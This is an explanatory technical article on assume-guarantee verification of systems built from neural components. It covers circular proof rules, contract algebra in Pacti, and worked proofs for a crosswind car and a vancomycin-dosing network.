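# Assume-guarantee verification of systems and world models built from separate neural components

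## Systems made of separate neural components, and the case for verifying them in parts

Assume-guarantee verification proves that a system is safe by proving a property of each component and then combining the proofs. A component is a part of the system with declared inputs and outputs, such as a neural network that reads camera images or a program that sets the brakes. Each component has a contract, which consists of an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee about its behavior that holds whenever the assumption does. Computer scientists developed the method for finite-state hardware and software. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed extending it to vehicles and other autonomous systems in which some components are neural networks.

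Robotaxis are the best-known systems of this kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving software with several large learned components. A sensor fusion encoder merges camera, lidar and radar signals. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes such as a burning car on the road. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the vehicle. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories.

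Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). That is a great deal of evidence, but it concerns the roads and software versions that produced it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a million safe miles suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles in the same operating conditions, but that this inference might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars. Formal verification aims to establish a claim about every case that a mathematical model allows, including cases that no car has encountered.

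### The closed loop

The model is usually a loop that repeats at every time step. In the notation of Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, it has four stages:

- sensing: o = g(s, e)
- perception: ŝ = h(o)
- control: u = π(ŝ)
- dynamics: s′ = f(s, u)

Here s is the true state of the system, such as the car's position and speed, and e is everything else that affects the sensor reading, such as lighting or weather. The sensor g turns these into an observation o, typically an image. The perception network h turns the image into an estimate ŝ of the state, the controller π picks an action u from the estimate, and the dynamics f give the next state s′. Substituting each line into the next gives the whole loop, s′ = f(s, π(h(g(s, e)))). The controller receives only the estimate ŝ, so an error in perception turns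 into a wrong action, which changes the next state and with it the next image.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) studies a lane-keeping car whose state is the position of its front axle and its heading. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a 512 × 256 image, and further processing reduces them to the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The controller converts those two numbers into a steering angle, and three lines of trigonometry compute the car's next state.

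For a car alone on a straight road, f is that simple. Nobody has comparable equations for a pedestrian or for traffic at a junction, so engineers train a network on recorded behaviour and use it in place of f. A world model is a model, usually learned, that predicts how the state of an environment changes in response to actions. Many world models also generate the observations, so they replace g as well, and some replace only g. For example, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces a car's camera with a network that renders an image from the car's distance, its speed and a few physical quantities such as lighting, but keeps the braking equations unchanged.

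### What a proof has to show

A state is a set of values that determines what can happen next, given future inputs. A trace is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the loop produces from one starting state under one sequence of environmental conditions. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens on any trace, and engineers often express it as a set U of unsafe states that no trace may enter. The running example in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) is a car in a crosswind. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road.

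No finite simulation can establish that the system never enters U, because "never" has no time limit. The standard solution is an invariant, a set I of states that the system never leaves once inside. Suppose that I contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that for every s in I and every permitted e, the next state f(s, π(h(g(s, e)))) is also in I. Then, by induction, every trace avoids U forever, so a condition on single steps is enough to prove safety over unlimited time.

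The alternative is reachability analysis, which computes the set of states the system could occupy after one step, then two, and so on up to some horizon. Most automatic tools treat a network together with its physical surroundings this way. Daggitt and colleagues point out that these tools usually give guarantees only for a bounded time, and that their performance falls quickly as the horizon or the system grows.

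Parallel composition, written M₁ ∥ M₂, combines two components into a system by running them side by side and connecting the outputs of each to the matching inputs of the other. A joint state of the system consists of one state for each component. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe an emergency braking system as the composition of a braking controller, a vehicle and a perception network. The property they want is that whenever the traffic light is red, the car's speed reaches zero within three seconds.

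### State explosion

The main difficulty comes from that last definition. Two small components with 100 states each have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states, and ten have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. Verification researchers call this growth state explosion. Taken one at a time, the same ten components have 1,000 states in total. According to Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis in *Model Checking*, the paper that accompanied their Turing Award, listing the joint states outright is adequate for systems of about 10⁶ states. A machine that visited a billion joint states per second would need about 3,200 years to visit 10²⁰.

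The number of states alone overstates the difficulty of verification. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, verified models with more than 10²⁰ states by storing sets of states as compact logical diagrams instead of lists, and later refinements raised the count past 10¹²⁰. The method depends on the state graph being regular, as it is for a circuit that repeats one cell many times, so that a small diagram can describe it. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network to be regular in this way, and its input space is far larger. Păsăreanu and colleagues count the possible colour images of 1,000 × 600 pixels as 256 to the power 1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits.

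Positions and speeds are continuous, so a verifier cannot list their values. Instead, it divides each variable's range into intervals and tries to prove the property for each resulting cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, the state has two variables, distance and speed, on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, and the horizon is 11.9 seconds. On the grayscale version of the task, with an image generator from earlier work in place of the camera, they settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding an unsafe trajectory in each of the other 3,464. Analysing the whole loop at once therefore works on a problem of this size, but it took 1,043 GPU-hours. With four state variables at the same resolution and the same compute per cell, it would take about ten million GPU-hours.

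Larger networks also take more compute to verify per cell. On the colour version, the same team gave the verifier about 10 GPU-hours with each of several perception networks. It proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters and 10 with an attention-based network of 1.73 million parameters, although the larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

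### A modular system and a modular world model

A deployed system and a world model can both have several learned components, but proving a property of one does not prove it of the other. The deployed system uses networks to perceive, predict and control. Engineers use the world model to train or check an agent.

Waymo has a driver and a simulator. The simulator includes the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate camera and lidar data for rare situations, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo uses this model to test the driver, not to steer cars. Most world models are not modular. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *BRICKS-WM* that the usual design mixes the agent and its surroundings in one internal state, so changing the robot requires retraining the whole model. Their model has one component for the agent, another for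 the background, and a learned signal between them.

State explosion affects world models too. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) shows, for a very general class of models, that when two models run together, the memory of the combination is the product of their memories. The paper also studies splitting a large model into smaller ones. In one example, an agent is on a grid, and one component tracks its horizontal position while another tracks its vertical position. On a 100 × 100 grid, each component has 100 positions to track, whereas a single model would have 10,000.

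A world model limits what a proof can cover, whatever the model's structure. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier certifies that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, which has to include every future effect that bears on safety. If the model leaves out black ice, the certificate doesn't cover black ice. Sifakis, in the Turing Award paper, asks for a checkable relation between a system and its model which ensures that whatever is true of the model is true of the system. Hardware engineers can generate such models from the circuit description. For learned models, this relation has so far mostly been measured rather than proved. Akinwande and colleagues report that their colour images score 0.823 on a structural similarity scale, compared with 0.489 for the earlier generator, and they state that no formal guarantee links their model to the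 camera. Their reference images came from a driving simulator, so applying a proof to real roads would also require accounting for differences between the simulator and those roads.

### What is hard about neural components

Unlike most conventional programs, a perception network comes with training data rather than an account of what it should do. Hsieh and colleagues call the correctness of such networks "hard if not impossible to specify", since no one can define a lane as a rule about pixel intensities. It is easy, however, to specify that the whole car must stay between the lines. Much of the work on perception therefore starts from the safety requirement on the system and derives a condition that the network must meet.

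A verifier cannot divide a neural network into meaningful parts. Engineers prove properties of ordinary code by following its steps, each of which has a meaning, such as computing a distance or comparing it with a threshold. The intermediate values between a network's layers have no such meaning, and Daggitt and colleagues conclude that a network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition". The smallest unit with a usable contract is therefore the whole network. A neural-network verifier, a program that proves or refutes a stated relation between a network's inputs and outputs, can be applied to the whole network, but the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks.

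Networks also change between releases, and a proof about the old weights does not automatically cover the new ones. Waymo, for example, describes an ongoing cycle in which software flags poor driving, generates better alternatives and trains the driving system on them before the next release.

### Verifying again after a change

Retraining supplies a second reason for working in parts, apart from state explosion. Daggitt and colleagues write a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the conventional software around it and W the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they look for a condition ψ on the network alone and prove two statements:

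ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

In this formula, f is any candidate controller, not the dynamics of the loop above. The second statement contains the difficult reasoning about motion and time, but it does not depend on the actual network N, so if retraining changes N to N′, only ψ(N′) has to be proved.

A verifier can reuse earlier work even for that obligation. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses the sets that an earlier proof computed to contain each layer's possible outputs. In a six-layer network, keeping the sets after layers 2 and 4 divides the new proof into three shorter ones. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts from the tree of case splits used to verify the old network, so the verifier does not have to find those splits again.

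Verifying in parts saves the most work when one component changes and the rest stay fixed, but this is not always how systems are trained. Waymo trains its model end to end, with error signals passing back through all the components, so a single training run can change every network. The components also exchange learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no declared meaning, so it is hard to write assumptions about them. Contracts are probably easier to write for the explicit objects and road maps that the model also produces, which Waymo uses for safety checks. Every method in this field is at risk from entanglement, which is dependence between components that bypasses their declared interfaces.

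Proofs about separate components can also fail to cover the whole system. Suppose a perception network provably estimates distance to within half a metre in daylight, and a controller is provably safe as long as the estimate is that accurate. Together, these proofs don't guarantee safety at dusk. In a closed loop, the controller's actions also determine which images the network receives next, so each component's assumption depends on how the other behaves. Sifakis was sceptical on more general grounds. He wrote that finding suitable assumptions may take as much effort as verifying the whole system at once, and he expected useful results only for particular classes of systems and properties. For systems and world models with learned components, then, which conditions allow separately proved guarantees to combine into a guarantee for the whole system?

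## The assume-guarantee rule and the conditions under which it holds

Separate proofs about two components always combine if only one component relies on the other. If each relies on the other, as in a closed loop, the proofs combine only under conditions on timing, the starting state and the kind of property.

### The simple rule

Verification researchers write a claim about one component as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, in which A is an assumption, M a component and P a property. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, define the triple as true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. With "true" in place of A there is nothing to assume, so ⟨true, M, P⟩ means that P holds in every system that contains M. The simplest rule joins two triples:

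from ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

To prove the rule, consider any system that contains both M₁ and M₂. The system satisfies A because it contains M₂. Since it satisfies A and contains M₁, it also satisfies P.

In the emergency braking example that Păsăreanu and colleagues gave in 2018, M₁ consists of the braking controller and the vehicle, and M₂ is the perception network. A suitable assumption A is that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. To prove ⟨A, M₁, P⟩, engineers analyse speeds and stopping times without needing images, and to prove ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, they analyse images without needing vehicle dynamics.

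The rule saves work only if A is much simpler than M₂. If M₁ and M₂ have 100 states each and a 5-state automaton can express A, checking each component against A involves about 500 joint states, compared with 10,000 for the whole system. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that for communicating programs the rule is also complete, meaning that whenever the system satisfies P, some assumption makes both triples true. But the proof takes A to be M₂ itself, so completeness does not guarantee an assumption small enough to save work. A later section covers algorithms that compute the weakest assumption, the least restrictive one that still works.

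Assume-guarantee reasoning dates from the early 1980s and was earlier called rely-guarantee or assumption-commitment reasoning. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified processes that communicate only through messages, using a pair of assertions for each process, similar to the precondition and postcondition of an ordinary program. Cliff Jones (1983) gave a rule for programs that share memory. Amir Pnueli (1985) wrote assumptions and guarantees in temporal logic, a language with operators for "always" and "eventually". Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, say the first theorem they know of that allows two components to rely on each other is Misra and Chandy's.

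### When components rely on each other

Such mutual reliance is common in engineering. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of safety-critical computers. The computers can synchronise their clocks only if they agree on which of them belong to the group, and they can agree on membership only if their clocks are synchronised. The obvious rule for such cases is circular:

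from ⟨P₂, M₁, P₁⟩ and ⟨P₁, M₂, P₂⟩, infer ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P₁ ∧ P₂⟩.

This rule is unsound. Suppose M₁ sets x := y and M₂ sets y := x with no delay, so the assignments act as the simultaneous equations x = y and y = x. If y is 0 then x is 0, and if x is 0 then y is 0, so both triples are true for the properties x = 0 and y = 0. The rule then implies that both variables are 0, but x = y = 1 also solves the equations.

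Even with a delay, the rule fails for "eventually" properties. In Rushby's example, x and y both start at 0. M₁ waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1, while M₂ waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. M₁ therefore guarantees that x eventually becomes 1 if y does, and M₂ guarantees the reverse. But when the two run together, each can wait for the other forever, leaving x and y at 0.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows that if circular reasoning were valid without restriction, a component's guarantee could serve as its own assumption. Since any statement implies itself, anyone could then prove anything about any component.

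### Induction over time

The circular rule is sound when three conditions hold. Each guarantee must be true at the start. Each component's guarantee at step t must depend on the other's guarantee only up to step t − 1. The guarantees must also be safety properties, so that any violation happens at a specific step.

Suppose a guarantee fails, and let t be the first step at which one does. The start is safe, so t is not 0. Both guarantees hold at every step before t, so each component's assumption holds up to t − 1, and each component therefore meets its guarantee at t. This contradicts the choice of t.

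With a delay, the equations above become xₜ₊₁ = yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = xₜ. If both variables start at 0, they stay at 0. If both start at 1, they stay at 1 even though each component still satisfies its triple, so the rule needs the condition on the initial values. The argument does not apply to "eventually y is 1", because there is no single step at which that property first fails.

In the closed loop of the previous section, only the dynamics involve a delay. The network's estimate at step t depends on the image at step t, and the controller acts on that estimate at once, but the action changes the car's position only at step t + 1. One delay in the cycle is enough. Suppose that a car starts within 1 metre of the lane centre, and that engineers have proved two statements:

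- Whenever the car is within 1 metre of the centre, the network's error is at most 0.25 metres.
- Whenever the car is within 1 metre of the centre and the error is at most 0.25 metres, the car is still within 1 metre one step later.

Each statement assumes what the other guarantees, yet by induction both the position bound and the error bound hold at every step. The set of positions within 1 metre of the centre is an invariant, as defined in the previous section, and the assume-guarantee argument proves this in two parts. Components that interact in continuous time have no next step to use in the induction, so their proofs use Lyapunov functions, which the section on coupled dynamics models covers.

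Abadi and Lamport build the delay into the meaning of a specification. They require that, for every n ≥ 0, if the assumption E holds for the first n states, then the guarantee M holds for the first n + 1. The case n = 0 covers the safe start. This requirement is stricter than the ordinary implication "if E holds then M holds", which allows M to fail before E does. Abadi and Lamport argue that the stricter form excludes no real implementation, because a component could exploit the looser one only by predicting that its environment was about to break the assumption, or by reacting to the breach instantaneously.

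Their Composition Theorem works for any number of components. In outline, engineers show that the assumption about the outside world and all the components' guarantees together imply each component's assumption and the system's guarantee. When they derive the components' assumptions, they may use only the safety part of each guarantee, so no component's assumption can depend on a guarantee that another component will eventually do something. By 1994 Abadi and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples, and they remarked that formal reasoning about systems was still rare.

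*Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) shows that "eventually" properties can also be proved by circular reasoning. The method represents a proof as a graph, with an arrow from one property to another if the proof of the second assumes the first. An ordinary arrow means the proof may assume the first property at the current step, and a delay arrow means it may assume that property only up to the previous step. Every cycle must contain at least one delay arrow. For "eventually" properties, the induction is over the time when a wait begins, not when it ends.

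McMillan applied this to a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction needs operands that another instruction produces, so the proof that operands arrive and the proof that results arrive rely on each other. This is not circular, because the instruction that produces an operand always enters the processor at least one step before the one that uses it. The proof holds for any number of registers and execution units. It reduced to five automatic checks, none with more than 20 state variables, and took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz computer. Rushby's two waiting components fail the rule's test, as they should, because at step 0 there is no earlier step to make assumptions about, and M₁ would have to guarantee on its own that x reaches 1.

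Rushby checked the two-component version of McMillan's rule in the PVS proof assistant, using a short induction on the time step. The rule is sound but not complete, so some correct systems can't be proved correct with it. Namjoshi and Trefler (2000), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, showed that several circular rules are also incomplete and gave a new one that is complete. They also showed how to efficiently convert proofs between their circular rules and non-circular rules. These circular rules therefore make proofs easier to write, but they can't be used to prove anything beyond what the simple rule can prove with a well-chosen assumption.

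### Contracts as pairs

A triple describes one component in one proof. To store, compare and reuse such descriptions, engineers treat a contract as an object in its own right, a pair C = (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, follow definitions by Albert Benveniste and colleagues in which everything is a set of behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of all the variables, a component M is the set of behaviours it can produce, and A and G are the sets of behaviours in which the assumption and the guarantee hold. Running two components together leaves only the behaviours that both allow, so M₁ ∥ M₂ = M₁ ∩ M₂. A component satisfies the contract if

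M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, if every behaviour of M in which the assumption holds is one in which the guarantee holds. Outside A, the component may do anything.

The formulas for combining contracts are shortest when G already includes every behaviour outside A. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the complement of A, puts any contract in this form without changing which components satisfy it. Nuzzo (2024), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, gives the operations in these terms:

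- refinement: C₁ ≼ C₂ if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂
- composition: C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)
- conjunction: C₁ ∧ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)

One contract refines another if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. Suppose a braking proof relies on a network whose contract guarantees distance estimates accurate to within 1 metre for cars up to 40 metres away. A contract that guarantees accuracy to within 0.5 metres for cars up to 60 metres away refines the first, so a network that meets it can replace the old one and the proof still holds.

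Conjunction joins two contracts for the same component. If one contract limits a network's error to 0.5 metres by day and another limits it to 2 metres by night, their conjunction assumes that it is day or night and guarantees the matching bound. Merging, a related operation, combines contracts whose assumptions must all hold at once, such as one about accuracy and one about response time.

Composition describes two connected components. The terms ¬G₁ and ¬G₂ in its assumption contain only behaviours in which a component breaks its own contract. Correct components never produce these behaviours, so the system's contract need not exclude them. Each component's guarantee can therefore discharge part of the other's assumption.

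Incer and colleagues give an example with two signal buffers in series. The first has input i and output o, assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second has input o and output o′, assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. The first buffer allows o to be as large as 2, which would violate the second buffer's assumption. Requiring i ≤ 1 prevents this, since then o ≤ i ≤ 1, and it also satisfies the first buffer's assumption. Chaining the guarantees gives o′ ≤ o ≤ i. The pair therefore has the contract (i ≤ 1, o′ ≤ i), which doesn't mention the internal signal o.

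### What Pacti computes

Pacti is an open-source Python tool that checks refinement and computes compositions, mergings and quotients. A user describes each component by its inputs, its outputs, its assumptions about the inputs, and its guarantees about the inputs and outputs. In the first version, each assumption and guarantee is a linear inequality.

The main technical task is removing internal signals such as o. Applying the composition formula literally gives a long expression that still contains o, and each further composition would make it longer. Pacti instead returns a shorter contract with a somewhat stronger assumption or weaker guarantee. This is safe because any system that satisfies the exact contract also satisfies the shorter one, but it can lose information.

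Given a contract C for the system and C′ for the part already built, the quotient C/C′ is the least demanding contract for the missing part such that the assembled system still refines C. Incer and colleagues used it to derive a requirement for a network that detects pedestrians at a crossing. The car had to behave correctly towards a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing and runs from 1 to 10. For the controller, they had computed a lower bound on this probability of 1.58r − 0.622, where r is the share of pedestrians that the network detects. The lower bound meets the requirement when r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d. The network must also detect at least 0.6 of pedestrians at every distance, because the controller's contract assumes this.

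The network must therefore detect about 96% of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 71% at distance 5. These figures show how to derive a network's target from a system requirement, but they shouldn't serve as a safety standard, because the system contract requires less as distance grows and nothing at distance 10. Incer and colleagues also fitted the controller's bound only over the detection rates they sampled.

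Until recently, Pacti could not represent time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extended it to GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic for statements about the starting state, what always holds and what happens again and again. The paper's example is an emergency braking system with a supervisor that issues speed commands and a vehicle whose speed is within 0.5 metres per second of each command one second later. The vehicle's next speed, in metres per second, must never exceed d − 1, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. The system therefore meets this requirement if the supervisor never commands a speed above d − 1.5.

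The temporal version is also sound but not exact. In one case that Narter and colleagues describe, their procedure gives an assumption that no environment can satisfy, although an exact calculation gives one that some environments satisfy. The running time depends mainly on how many variables must be eliminated. On one family of Boolean test problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six, and exceeded 600 seconds for eight. On problems with linear arithmetic, it stayed below 0.8 seconds for up to eight variables.

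Loops also need care in this algebra. For the equations x = y and y = x, the composition formula gives a contract that assumes x and y are not both nonzero and, on that assumption, guarantees that both are 0. This avoids the false conclusion that both are always 0, but x and y are internal to the pair, so nothing outside can make the assumption true. The 2023 version of Pacti returns an error when two components drive each other's inputs and their assumptions depend on those inputs. Users can still analyse a loop one step at a time, with separate variables for the state before and after the step. Incer and colleagues planned collision-free paths for five robots on a grid this way.

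### What every later proof relies on

The rules above are theorems, so if a compositional proof reaches a false conclusion about a real system, one of its premises is false. All the methods below rely on three premises: the interface is complete, each assumption holds when the loop runs, and each contract describes the deployed component.

An interface is complete if it lists every way one component can affect another. In Abadi and Lamport's programs, a process cannot change its inputs or read another process's internal variables, but their specifications can still leave a gap. For example, two queues in series, each with room for N items, should behave like one queue with room for 2N + 1. The obvious proof fails with their style of specification because the first queue's specification omits the final output and the second's omits the first input. Together, the two specifications allow both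 ends to change at the same instant, which the longer queue's specification forbids. Abadi and Lamport have to add a condition that the outputs of different components never change simultaneously. In a car, an interface could have a similar gap if it omitted a power supply or a training set that two networks share.

The assumption must also hold in the conditions the system meets when it runs, not only in those its engineers had in mind. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a braking system with a radar and a laser sensor. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy only if the car ahead has a certain minimum width, and the laser sensor's guarantee applies only in air free of rain and snow. In Narter and colleagues' example, the supervisor assumes that the road ahead becomes clear again and again. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road permanently, the assumption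 is false and the contract, read literally, guarantees nothing.

For perception, the premise ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ is usually the weak point, because it must hold for every scene the camera could face. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of it infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody has a precise model of the sensor and its surroundings. They propose to monitor the network's outputs against A while the system runs. Their 2018 proposal is instead to prove the network correct on limited regions of its input space and add guards that trigger a fail-safe action for inputs outside those regions. Either way, the system's safety also depends on the monitor or guard, and on having a safe action available when it triggers.

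Pacti and similar tools calculate with contracts and do not examine the components. According to *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), the composed contract holds provided that each component satisfies its own contract. A component may stop doing so after retraining or fine-tuning. When engineers cannot prove that a component satisfies its contract, they test it, but a passed test is weaker evidence than the rules require. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether testing can be soundly extended from single properties to contracts. Vin and colleagues instead attach a probability to each contract, which requires separate rules for combining contracts.

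## Contracts for a neural controller

When a network controls a vehicle or a device from a few physical measurements, engineers can often prove that it meets its contract instead of testing or monitoring it. The method used by Daggitt and colleagues, introduced in the first section, requires two proofs. The first shows that ψ(N), a condition on the network N alone, holds. The second shows that the system is safe when the network is replaced by any function that satisfies ψ, and it contains all the reasoning about time. This is the simple assume-guarantee rule, with the network as M₂ and everything else as M₁. The feedback loop doesn't make the argument circular, because ψ describes the network as a function from inputs to outputs, and that function stays the same whatever the rest of the system does.

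### One tool for each half

A neural-network verifier proves ψ(N) by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the contract's assumption but leads to an output that breaks its guarantee. Most networks in this section consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The verifier computes bounds on the outputs over a range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular unit's input is negative, and computes tighter bounds for each. Eight teams entered the 2025 contest for such tools (Kaulen, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

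The second half needs induction over unlimited time and sometimes calculus, so it suits an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a human-written proof. Theorem provers handle the networks themselves poorly, however. According to Daggitt and colleagues, earlier attempts to represent trained networks in three such provers all ran into problems of scale.

Their tool, Vehicle, is a small language in which an engineer writes ψ once. Vehicle translates ψ into queries for the Marabou verifier and into definitions for four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. It can also turn ψ into a training objective, as a later section describes.

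### The crosswind car

The car from the first section drives along a straight road in a crosswind, and the proof concerns only its sideways motion. Its state consists of the wind speed w, the position p measured from the centre of the road, the sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading x. At each time step, the four values change as follows:

- w′ = w + d, where the wind shift d is at most 1 in either direction
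- p′ = p + v + w′
- x′ = p′ + ε′, where the sensor error ε′ is at most 0.25 in either direction
- v′ = v + c(x′, x)

The network c receives the new reading and the previous one and returns a change in velocity. It has no measurement of the wind, which must change gradually but can reach any speed. Two successive positions are enough for the network to compensate, because their difference p′ − p equals v + w′, the combined drift from steering and wind.

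The contract applies whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre. With x₀ as the new reading and x₁ as the previous one, it requires

|c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

The contract requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of the linear rule x₁ − 2x₀. With a perfect sensor and a steady wind, that rule would bring the car exactly to the centre at the next step. Marabou can check the contract directly because the contract has two inputs, one output and only linear terms.

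The safety proof works out where the car will be one step later. Applying the dynamics again gives p″ = p′ + v′ + w″. Here v′ = v + c(x′, x) and w″ = w′ + d′, and v + w′ can be replaced by p′ − p, so

p″ = 2p′ − p + c(x′, x) + d′.

By the contract, c(x′, x) = x − 2x′ + r for some r smaller than 1.25 in size. The readings are x = p + ε and x′ = p′ + ε′. After substitution, both positions cancel:

p″ = ε − 2ε′ + r + d′.

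The sizes of the four terms add up to less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the car is less than 3 units from the centre and the next reading is less than 3.25 units from the centre. The contract's assumption holds again, and the same argument applies at every later step, so the car never leaves a road that extends 3 units to each side.

The induction also needs a suitable starting state, such as a car on the centre line with no sideways velocity, no wind and a reading of 0. After one step the car is at most 1 unit from the centre and its reading is at most 1.25, so the first two readings are in range. The conditions |p| < 3, |x − p| ≤ 0.25 and |p + v + w| < 2 together form an invariant. The third limits where the car will be after the next step, before the wind shifts again. A bound on position alone would not be an invariant, because a car in the middle of the road can still be moving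 sideways too fast to stay on it.

The same sum gives how far the network may deviate from the linear rule. If the sensor error can be as large as δ, the errors use up 3δ of the 3 units and the wind shift uses 1, leaving 2 − 3δ for the deviation. This is 1.25 at δ = 0.25. At δ = 2/3 it is 0, so even a network that followed the rule exactly would have no margin.

Daggitt and colleagues proved the car's safety in all four theorem provers, but the model checks the position only once per step and puts no limit on steering. For example, if successive readings are −3.25 and 3.25, the contract requires the network to change the sideways velocity by at least 8.5 units in a single step, which a real car might not manage.

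### Joining the two proofs

Inside the theorem prover, the network is a named function with no visible contents, and ψ appears as an axiom or assumption about it. While checking the proof, the Agda and Rocq versions can call Vehicle, which looks up the stored result from Marabou and compares a hash of the network file. The proof therefore fails to check if someone replaces the network without verifying it again. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions do not yet have this safeguard.

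The combined theorem is only as reliable as Marabou and the translation of ψ. The generated files in Daggitt and colleagues' appendix appear to contain a mistranslation, an error the group considers unlikely because Vehicle's language is so small. Both the Agda file and the Rocq file rescale each sensor reading before it enters the network. The Agda file computes (x + 4)/8, but the Rocq file has x + 4/8, which by the usual order of operations is x + 0.5. At most one of them can match the query that Marabou answered. The theorem prover cannot detect such an error because it accepts ψ without proof.

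### A drug-dosing device

The same team's second case study is a device that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. Its network has five inputs (the drug level in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output, the dose. The body model treats the patient as a single container of volume V that absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

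C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

to the drug level. The contribution peaks at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then decays. The contract ψ requires that the current level plus the peak contribution of the new dose never exceed a safe limit.

In the file exported to Rocq, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and the limit is 30. Each unit of dose then adds about 0.0415 to the level at its peak, so at a level of C the network may give at most about 24 × (30 − C) units. (The verification command printed in the paper has the two rates the other way round, which would make each dose appear about 22% weaker.)

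The theorem is that if the level starts between 0 and the limit, it stays there at every moment, after any number of doses. The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Doses are 2 time units apart and each one peaks after about 0.25, so the contributions of all earlier doses are falling when a new one arrives. The total therefore can't rise above the level at that moment plus the new dose's peak, and ψ keeps that sum within the limit.

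The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses roughly 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. The team also had to add a lemma on differentiating the maximum of two functions. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. The proof doesn't show that the device would treat patients effectively, because the contract rules out overdoses but not doses too small to work. The team built the network to show that some network can satisfy the contract.

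### Reusing proofs from control theory

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) used the same split with different tools before Vehicle could do this. The second half of the split is a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix program steps with differential equations. The proof is about a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. A network is safe if it picks a permitted action in every state of the envelope's invariant.

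In the cruise-control example, a car approaches another that drives at constant speed. If the gap is p, the relative speed is v and the strongest braking is B, the invariant is that p is positive and 2Bp ≥ v², so there is still room for an emergency stop. The envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations only if there will still be room to stop at the next decision, 0.1 seconds later.

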